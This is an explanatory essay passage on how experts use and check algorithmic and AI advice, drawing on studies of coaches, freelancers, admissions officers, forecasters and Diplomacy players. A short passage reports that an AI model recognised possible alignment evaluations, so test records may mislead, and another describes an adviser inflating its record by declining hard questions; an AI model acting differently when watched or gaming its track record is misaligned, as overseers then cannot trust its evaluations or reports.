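Football coaches face a harder version of the doctor's problem. The doctor can test the machine on patients she would have chosen for a biopsy anyway, but a coach who hardly ever wants to go for it has almost no such tests. When he punts, he doesn't learn what going for it would have produced. Even an attempt provides less information than a biopsy, which shows whether the recommendation was right. If an attempt with a 55% chance of success fails, the recommendation may still have been right.

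Coaches can also watch other teams' attempts, though. Selective feedback helps explain why they learned slowly, but not why they preferred kicking in the first place.

A chess engine removes the selection in feedback, because it can grade both the move a player made and the one they rejected. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a supervisor who always learns whether the machine was right, whatever she decides, will discover which of them is better. Chess players' trust in engines fits this result, but engines are now so strong that almost any feedback would have convinced the players.

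Underuse alone is not evidence for this explanation, because many laboratory forecasters abandoned the better model even though they saw every result.

Field evidence is suggestive but indirect. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers, describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which ridesharing drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go if it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing. A driver who ignores the advice doesn't find out what the recommended location would have paid. But drivers may have known things the algorithm did not, and the study didn't vary what they could observe.

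The same overview describes an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which managers could delegate hiring decisions to an algorithm. Telling them how well they had performed at hiring raised the share who delegated from 34% to 50%. A lack of feedback had therefore kept some of them from delegating, although the missing feedback was about their own performance. A direct test of the model would give two groups the same machine, then show one group every result and the other only the results of the cases they acted on.

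People can also both overtrust and undertrust an algorithm without any failure to learn. In experiments on forecasting demand, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tend to take a fixed weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's. As a result, they follow the algorithm too closely when they know something important that it doesn't, and not closely enough when they don't. Telling them which facts the algorithm had used reduced the problem.

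### Overriding to look skilled

Even a supervisor who knows exactly how good the machine is may override it if someone is judging her skill. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. The worker is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and only he knows which. Skilled workers predict more accurately than the firm's algorithm, and unskilled workers less accurately. The manager sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's prediction and the outcome, and the worker wants the manager to think he is skilled.

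The firm would do best if skilled workers relied on their own judgment and unskilled workers copied the algorithm, but this can't last. If only skilled workers contradicted the algorithm, contradicting it would prove that a worker was skilled, even when his prediction was wrong. Every unskilled worker would then want to contradict it too.

Weitzner therefore looks for an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which no worker would gain by acting differently, given what the manager infers from workers' choices. In this equilibrium, skilled workers always report their own judgment. Unskilled workers who disagree with the algorithm sometimes override it, just often enough that overriding and copying it are equally good for their reputation.

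Suppose skilled workers are right 90% of the time, unskilled workers 60% and the algorithm 80%. Under Weitzner's equations, unskilled workers then override the algorithm in 55% of their disagreements with it. The table gives the manager's resulting estimate of the chance that a worker is skilled.

| Worker's prediction | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the algorithm | 73.0% | 31.1% |
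| Matched the algorithm | 53.6% | 13.0% |

When an unskilled worker disagrees with the algorithm, he is right 27.3% of the time. His expected reputation is then:

Overriding: 0.273 × 73.0 + 0.727 × 31.1 ≈ 42.5%.

Copying: 0.727 × 53.6 + 0.273 × 13.0 ≈ 42.5%.

A worker looks bad when he wrongly overrides the algorithm, but he looks worse when he makes the same wrong prediction as the algorithm, because skilled workers rarely make that mistake. An unskilled worker therefore has some protection if his override fails.

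The firm loses more than half of the algorithm's potential benefit. Workers would be right 75% of the time on average without the algorithm, and 85% with ideal use of it. In equilibrium they are right 79.5% of the time, slightly less often than the algorithm alone. Hiding the algorithm until workers had made their predictions would be worse, because their accuracy would fall to 75%.

A less accurate algorithm leads to more unjustified overrides. If it is right 65% of the time instead of 80%, unskilled workers should still copy it, but they override it in 89% of disagreements. Overriding is less risky for their reputation because their own judgment is right in 45% of disagreements, up from 27%. They also disagree with the algorithm slightly more often. As a result, unjustified overrides rise from 24% to 42% of all predictions.

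Weitzner's further reason is that skilled workers contradict a weaker algorithm more often, which makes overriding look better. In his equations, this is not a separate effect. Once the manager has seen the outcome, what she infers from an override depends on how often unskilled workers override, not on the algorithm's accuracy.

### When the reputation model applies

The argument holds only if some people judge better than the algorithm, which seems true in several fields. Weitzner cites research on bail decisions in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, so about 10% did better. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (2026), a study of smart vending machines, also found useful information in human overrides. Accepting only some of the overrides reduced excess stock without losing sales.

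No human plays chess better than an engine, so a player gains no reputation for skill by contradicting one. Reputation also can't fully explain why people rely too little on advice, since the tournament players in Lebanon often rejected a master's advice even though they answered anonymously.

Weitzner also assumes that the manager sees the outcome whatever the worker decides. This holds for a treasurer's cash-flow forecast but not for a decision not to order a biopsy. His argument and the selective-feedback model therefore apply to different jobs, or to different parts of the same job.

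The incentive to override is weaker if decisions are so frequent that the manager soon learns who is skilled, but noise can greatly delay this. In one of Weitzner's examples, skilled workers are right 62% of the time and unskilled workers 55%. Telling them apart at those rates takes roughly 400 predictions. The algorithm in that example is right 60% of the time, and unskilled workers override it in more than 98% of disagreements.

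Fourth downs don't fit his model well. People who override advice to look skilled should contradict it in both directions, but the coaches in the data almost never went for it when Romer's estimates favoured a kick. A coach in 2000 also couldn't have impressed an owner by defying a recommendation the owner had never seen.

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models a situation closer to the coaches' choice. In its model, an expert recommends either a safe option or a risky one, and stronger career concerns generally make the expert demand better evidence before recommending the risky one. This fits the coaches' preference for kicking. But the model also predicts that experts with better reputations will be more cautious, whereas in college football the coaches most likely to lose their jobs were more cautious.

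### What happens when the boss can see

Weitzner's theory predicts that people will follow an algorithm more when nobody can see them doing so. Explanations based on overconfidence or dislike of machines don't predict this. Almog (2026) tested the prediction in *Barriers to AI Adoption* with 450 American freelancers hired through Upwork, an online labour market. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After choosing a category, the worker saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. Almog told workers that the AI was right 85% of the time.

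A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and about 30% received an offer to repeat the job at double the pay. For one randomly chosen group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the others, she also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what she would see and that she was instructed to judge who would be most accurate at the same task with the same help.

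Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and in 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when switching was visible. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at choosing when to switch. Telling them that the specialist knew about their good track record did not help.

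Reputation was only part of the problem. Workers would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Those whose switching was visible fell 8.6 points short of that, compared with 5.9 points for those whose switching was private. Visibility therefore accounts for slightly less than a third of the larger shortfall. Overconfidence or a wish for control could explain much of the rest.

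Workers had good reason to expect a penalty for switching to the AI's answer. Almog later asked some of them to evaluate other workers and paid them according to how accurate a highly rated worker went on to be. These evaluators marked a worker down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer. If each switch lowers the score a third as much as an error, a worker who cares only about the score should switch when he is less than about 52% sure of his own answer (0.85 − 0.33), instead of 85%. Workers reduced their switching by only a seventh, so they may have expected a smaller penalty, or they may rarely have been between 52% and 85% sure.

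These penalties may have been partly rational. Fifty images are a noisy measure of ability, so an evaluator might reasonably think that a worker who scored well with few switches had better judgment. Almog also offered to add a sentence to workers' public profiles. Workers who expected the profile to reveal their reliance on AI were more than twice as likely to choose a sentence praising their confidence in their own judgment. Weitzner's skilled workers similarly stand out for their confidence to disagree.

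In an earlier online experiment, Almog (2025) found that people disregarded AI advice because of how others would see them, even when this could not affect their pay. This suggests that embarrassment or pride can lead people to disregard advice even without the career incentive of Weitzner's worker, who cares about his reputation because it determines his future wage.

Evidence from professionals is less clear-cut. Weitzner cites a study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations, and Almog cites one in which physicians thought that colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. Both studies support the claim that following a machine can harm a doctor's reputation. Radiologists also follow an algorithm less when they think its prediction is uncertain, as Weitzner's theory predicts, but a sensible doctor with no concern for reputation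 would do the same, as would someone with diminishing sensitivity to errors.

### Pressure to obey

Fear of blame can also make people follow a machine too closely. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss when a risky choice goes wrong after the algorithm recommended the safe one. Suppose she normally considers a failed risk and a missed opportunity equally bad. She then takes a risk if it is more than 50% likely to succeed. If a failure against advice feels twice as bad, she takes the risk only if its chance of success is above two thirds. If she estimates that chance at 60% from her own information, she follows the algorithm's advice, even though she would have taken the risk without it.

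Noise makes this worse because the harder the outcome is to predict, the more often her estimate falls between one half and two thirds, where fear of blame changes her decision. If she could always tell how a risk would turn out, the extra loss would never affect what she decides.

People worried about their reputation may therefore follow a machine too little or too much, depending partly on what their evaluators notice. The workers in Almog's study had a reason to follow the AI too little, because their evaluator could take every switch to its answer as a sign of weak judgment. A doctor has the opposite incentive if her hospital investigates only the overrides that harmed a patient, even when her overrides help patients on average.

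## Checking an AI adviser when results come late

Military commanders and company directors make few comparable decisions, and when a result finally arrives, they may struggle to trace it to any one choice. Two experiments from 2026 resemble this kind of work more than football or chess do, and the participants in both couldn't quickly find out whether the advice was good.

### Two advisers and one score

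In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied 26 video-game players who each commanded a naval group in six short battles. Each player divided five aircraft between defending their own aircraft carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send on defense, and another recommended how many to send on the attack. Players could watch the score change, but they couldn't tell from it which earlier choice had caused the damage.

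Aircraft stayed active for only two minutes after launch, so players scored best when they held defenders back and sent them out gradually. But the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less than defence, yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking later, even when they kept the same defence.

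Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser. Players who switched strategies did move away from the attack adviser's recommendation to attack early, but they may have just wanted to keep aircraft in reserve, whatever they thought of the advisers. Parakh and Feigh collected ratings of trust in each adviser but did not analyse them, so the study shows how strategies changed after a loss but not whether players' reliance on the advisers changed.

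Players who judged the advisers by final score would also have tended to prefer the poorly trained ones. Parakh and Feigh used those advisers in the easy games, where scores were usually higher, and used well-trained ones in the medium and hard games.

People seem to judge AI systems better when feedback is fast. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams with AI teammates. A team could mute an AI that kept answering wrongly, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have without it. But 73% of the muting decisions came after the ideal moment. On questions that teams answered after seeing AI suggestions, errors fell from 28% to 18% with practice, although some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the questions.

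When the humans and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence predicted who was right about as well as a coin toss. An adviser's claim to be 90% sure is useful only if someone has checked how often such claims are right.

### Admissions officers and two equally good models

In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers at a selective US university saw an algorithm's score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers built two models that predicted admission about equally well, one trained on the previous year's decisions and the other on those of the previous two years. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and a random draw decided which score the officers saw. The officers did not know which model it came from and saw no measure of its uncertainty.

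Among applicants with two different scores, officers admitted 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance (95% interval about −0.2 to 1.1). The study rules out a difference much larger than one point, but one point is still possible. The university admitted so few applicants that an increase of that size would mean a quarter more admissions, which would matter to applicants.

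The experiment can't show whether officers ignored the scores or used them while discounting small differences. Officers did admit more applicants with high scores, but the models predicted admission from much of the same information the officers had, so the scores would have tracked their decisions even if nobody had looked at them.

Nobody can call the officers' behaviour underreliance either, because an admissions decision has no correct answer and the scores only estimated what the office would have decided in the past. The university also meant the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, not as recommendations. Saying that officers should have followed the scores more would require evidence that following them improved decisions.

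### Scoring forecasts made in advance

Experts can test an AI adviser on forecasts that can be checked long before the final result. Suppose a company is considering entering a foreign market, a decision it makes once in ten years. Its managers ask the adviser for the probabilities of earlier events, such as the regulator granting a licence by June or a rival cutting prices before autumn. They write down their own probabilities before they see the adviser's and store both where nobody can change them. As each date passes, they score both forecasts, for example with the Brier score, on which lower is better.

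Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The adviser says 70% and the managers say 60%.

If it happens: adviser 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, managers 2 × 0.4² = 0.32.

If it doesn't: adviser 2 × 0.7² = 0.98, managers 2 × 0.6² = 0.72.

The adviser's average score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98, or 0.42, and the managers' is 0.44. The adviser is better, but the managers get the better score 30% of the time. If every question were like this one, it would take about 660 questions to detect the difference by the standard used earlier for football games. If the managers said 40% instead of 60%, about 73 questions would be enough. Scoring forecasts can identify a poor forecaster fairly quickly, but it takes much longer to tell two good ones apart.

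The questions also need to be reasonably independent, since ten forecasts about one rival's plans may all depend on the same boardroom decision.

Two forecasters must answer the same questions to be compared fairly. Someone right 95% of the time on easy questions may be a worse forecaster than someone right 60% of the time on hard ones. Profits are hard to compare for a similar reason. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That profit depends partly on which bets the AI chose and how much it staked on each, so it doesn't show how the AI would compare with a company's managers on the managers' own questions.

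Good forecasts don't guarantee good recommendations, because a decision depends on the difference between the options. An adviser could predict sales in the new market accurately but misjudge what the money would earn elsewhere, and so recommend entering when the company should stay out. Another might overestimate the profit from both options by the same amount, so that its forecasts score badly but its recommendation is still right. If the company stays out, nobody can score a forecast of its sales in that market.

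The managers can partly avoid this problem by asking about events that don't depend on their choice, such as the size of the market or the date of a new regulation. These forecasts test the adviser's knowledge of the country, but not its understanding of what the company's entry would change. A good record may also be misleading if the system recognises when it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

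### Professional forecasters against the best bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares professional forecasters with AI systems on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* how far a team of ten professionals has led a team of top bots.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
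| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

A single season was enough to show that the professionals were better in 2025. In summer 2026, they led by only 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). This implies a standard error of roughly 3.2 points, so the data fit anything from a six-point lead for the bots to a slightly larger lead for the professionals. Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.26 points would take about 1,200 times as many questions.

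An organisation doesn't need to settle a difference that small, because it would lose little by choosing the slightly worse forecaster. But the data are also compatible with either side leading by five points, which might matter. An overall tie can also hide large differences between subjects. If the bots are better on economics and the professionals on elections, a manager would want to know. But splitting the questions by subject leaves even fewer for each comparison.

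The answer also depends on which forecasters you compare. In the individual rankings for summer 2026, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots instead of only the ten best, the bot team finished 12 points behind the professionals. A manager who hears that "AI" now forecasts as well as professionals should ask which AI, and whether its developer's other systems perform as well.

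Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similarly close contest on a separate benchmark, between AI models and people with exceptional forecasting records. When one side was clearly better, a person without special knowledge could usually follow it. If the two are now nearly equal, an expert who oversees an AI adviser may have to choose between them based on the information each has about the particular case.

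### Giving out advice at random

An organisation can test what an AI adviser knows by checking its forecasts. To find out whether the advice improves decisions, the organisation can randomly choose who receives it and compare their results with those of people who don't. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, unlike bold and cautious football teams.

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) used this method in Diplomacy, a strategy board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and then all move at once. They recruited 41 people, some new to the game and some experienced, for 12 games. Each turn, they randomly chose whether a player saw recommended moves, suggested messages to other players, both, or neither. The advice came from Cicero, an AI system that also played and won eight of the games.

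Players gained slightly fewer points in turns without advice and the most in turns with both kinds. Suggested messages alone seemed to do harm. These differences are only suggestive, because the 1,070 turns came from just 12 games and one player's gain is often another's loss. Also, a good advised move may gain points two turns later, when the player is no longer receiving advice, and the comparison would then count those points toward the wrong turn. Assigning advice for a whole game would solve this, but each player would then provide only one case per game.

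Novices accepted 32.6% of the recommended moves and veterans only 6.4%. Veterans may have relied too little on Cicero, which plans moves extremely well, or they may have had good reason to refuse. Gu and colleagues note that Cicero sometimes recommended attacking a player with whom the person wanted an alliance. Cicero also updated its advice after every message a player sent. If the count includes each update, players who negotiated more would seem to accept a smaller share of its advice.

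A low acceptance rate makes the value of advice harder to measure. Suppose every accepted recommendation helps novices and veterans equally and ignored ones have no effect. Veterans accept about a fifth as many, so the advice helps them a fifth as much, and detecting the benefit takes about 26 times as many turns. Comparing people who have the advice with people who don't measures its value given how people use it, which may be very little even if the advice is excellent. If the comparison includes only those who followed the advice, it can also miss a benefit to people who read a recommendation and then find a better move of their own.

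Withholding advice at random is hard to justify if the organisation already believes that the advice helps. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random between two models that seemed equally good, so no applicant received a score from a model known to be worse. A hospital could compare two diagnostic programs in the same way. It would learn which program leads to better decisions, but not whether using either is better than using neither.

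Managers could also flip a coin when two options look equally good to both them and the adviser. This does little harm and shows them the results of options they would otherwise reject, which the doctor's biopsies could not do. But options that look equally good probably differ little, so it takes many cases to learn which is better.

A company that enters a new market once in ten years can't test an AI adviser by randomising which entries get its advice. It could randomise smaller decisions, such as where to open branches, or have 40 teams of managers play through the same simulated entry and give half of them the adviser. With 40 teams, the test would detect only a large benefit. The simulation would also rest on assumptions about how customers and rivals behave, so an adviser could do well by giving advice that fits those assumptions rather than the real market.

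### Grading decisions with a stronger evaluator

Chess players don't need to wait for the result of a game because an engine can grade each move. The same approach could work elsewhere if an evaluator can judge decisions better than both the adviser and the expert. The evaluator must also use the right standard, since the best move for an engine can be a bad one for a weaker player.

Few strategic decisions have such an evaluator. Even Parakh and Feigh, who knew every rule of their game, had no proven best strategy and used the one that had scored best in the games people played. An organisation might instead have the options graded by outside experts, a different AI system, or the same system with much more time to think. To limit outcome bias, the graders should not know how the decision turned out. They also should not know which option came from the AI.

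An imperfect grader can still be useful. Suppose the adviser's choice is better than the expert's in 60% of their disagreements, and the grader picks the better option 70% of the time. The adviser then wins

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54,

or 54% of the verdicts. A perfect grader would need about 200 disagreements to show that the adviser is better, and this one would need about 1,200.

Grading more cases doesn't help if the grader shares the adviser's blind spots. Suppose the adviser is right in 40% of its disagreements with the expert. The grader always recognises a good recommendation but misses half of the adviser's mistakes because it learned from similar data. It will side with the adviser in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, of the disagreements, even though the adviser is worse than the expert. A larger sample would make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

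Checking advice before results arrive is increasingly hard for people who oversee the strongest AI systems, because any available evaluator is likely to be weaker than the adviser or closely related to it. A weaker evaluator can still check some things, such as whether a plan stays within its budget or relies on a false claim, but it can't determine whether an unusual strategy that passes those checks is excellent or mistaken.

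Unlike the other methods, grading can assess a single unrepeatable decision before the result arrives. But the grade depends on the grader's judgment, and an expert panel that has never seen a comparable decision may be guessing too.

### Subtracting known luck

In poker, the cards often matter more than skill in any one hand, so researchers who compare players need many thousands of hands. They can reduce that number with a method called AIVAT, which removes much of the luck they can identify. For each card dealt, it compares the estimated value of the player's position after that card with the average over all the cards that could have come:

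adjusted result = actual result − (estimated value after the card − average estimated value).

Suppose a player has a one-in-four chance of drawing a card that completes a strong hand. An evaluator estimates that the position is worth $90 with the card and −$10 without it. The average estimate before the draw is therefore 0.25 × $90 + 0.75 × (−$10) = $15. The player actually wins $100 with the card and loses $20 without it.

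Good card: 100 − (90 − 15) = $25.

Any other card: −20 − (−10 − 15) = $5.

The actual results average 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × (−20), or $10 a hand. The adjusted results also average $10, even though the evaluator's estimates were wrong, because the corrections for lucky and unlucky cards cancel out on average whatever values the evaluator assigns. Better estimates remove more of the noise but don't change the average. Here the gap between a lucky and an unlucky hand shrinks from $120 to $20, a factor of six, so the researchers need only 1/36 as many hands to measure the average equally well.

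AIVAT can also correct for a poker program's random choices, such as whether to bluff, if the researchers know the probabilities the program uses. Real hands involve several cards and many decisions, so the reduction in the number of hands needed is usually smaller than in this example. Neil Burch and colleagues, who developed the method, found that it reduced that number by more than a factor of ten in one form of poker.

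Poker suits the method because everyone knows the odds of drawing each card. A football analyst has to estimate the odds of a fumble or a missed kick. If those estimates are wrong, the corrections no longer cancel out and can favour one team's decisions over another's. Much of football's luck also doesn't come from separate events that an analyst could assign odds to.

A company can apply the idea roughly. Suppose it earns $3 million less than planned in its new market, and $2 million of the shortfall comes from a currency movement. Market prices for future currency exchange give a reasonable estimate of what the company could have expected, so its managers can leave most of the $2 million out when they assess the decision. They should not leave out losses from a rival's price cut, because the company's own arrival may have provoked the cut, which would make those losses partly an effect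 of the decision.

The managers should agree in advance which events they will treat as luck. Otherwise, both supporters and critics of the adviser can blame luck for any result that contradicts their view. An honest adjustment for these events makes the result less noisy, but the company still has only one market entry to judge from and can't see what would have happened if it had stayed out.

### Advisers that sometimes decline to advise

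These checks take effort, and so does weighing each recommendation. Developers are working on AI systems that decline to answer when their advice is likely to be wrong or of little use. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, released in October 2026, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues report an experiment on how people respond to such a system.

The 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest savings or which credit card to choose. Every decision had two good options, and when the AI gave advice, it always recommended one of them. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer, but they never learned whether they had been right. The AI declined to advise one randomly chosen group on two of the middle four decisions, while the other group received advice every time. Both groups received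 advice on the last two decisions, where Wolczynski and colleagues measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

Among participants who rated their own financial skill highly, 53.3% switched their answers after advice from an AI that sometimes declined to give it, compared with 38.2% after advice from one that always gave it. Among the rest, the share fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that chance could explain. The evidence that the two groups responded differently is stronger (p = 0.016). The effect varied with how skilled people thought they were, but not detectably with how well they had answered before seeing advice.

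An AI that sometimes declined to give advice seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest in its advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the experiment but only 41% later. With the AI that sometimes declined, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. Unlike the laboratory forecasters who abandoned a model after watching it err, these participants never saw the AI make a mistake.

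Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Self-rated experts found the AI that sometimes declined less demanding to work with, but the researchers estimate that lower effort explains only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points. Some experts may also have tired of pointless corrections from the constant adviser. Where the other AI declined, the constant adviser recommended switching to the alternative good option, even if the participant had already chosen well. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but with only 115 self-rated experts in the whole study, they could have missed one.

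Accepting more advice doesn't always improve decisions, because an expert may just switch from one good option to another. But a further analysis found that the AI that sometimes declined to advise also raised experts' final accuracy relative to that of other participants. It is unknown whether this would hold for an adviser that makes mistakes, because this one never did. It also declined at random, whereas a real system would decline on particular kinds of decisions.

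An AI adviser can improve its record by declining to answer hard questions. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 55% on hard ones, and half the questions are hard. If it answers everything, it is right 72.5% of the time. If it declines the hard questions, its record rises to 90%, although it is no more accurate on either kind of question. A fair check compares the adviser with the expert on the questions the adviser answered. If the expert gets 88% of those right alone, the adviser adds little, and the expert still has to answer the hard questions without help.

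Football coaches would lose little if a model declined to give advice on the fourth downs where it is uncertain, and they could then concentrate on the plays where the advice is clear. But unlike the warnings that helped strong chess players, an unexplained refusal gives people no reason to think harder about a decision. They may assume the options are equally good when in fact the system has no data on such cases. In a market entry or a military crisis, a lack of data is the more likely reason for the refusal, and it calls for more caution.
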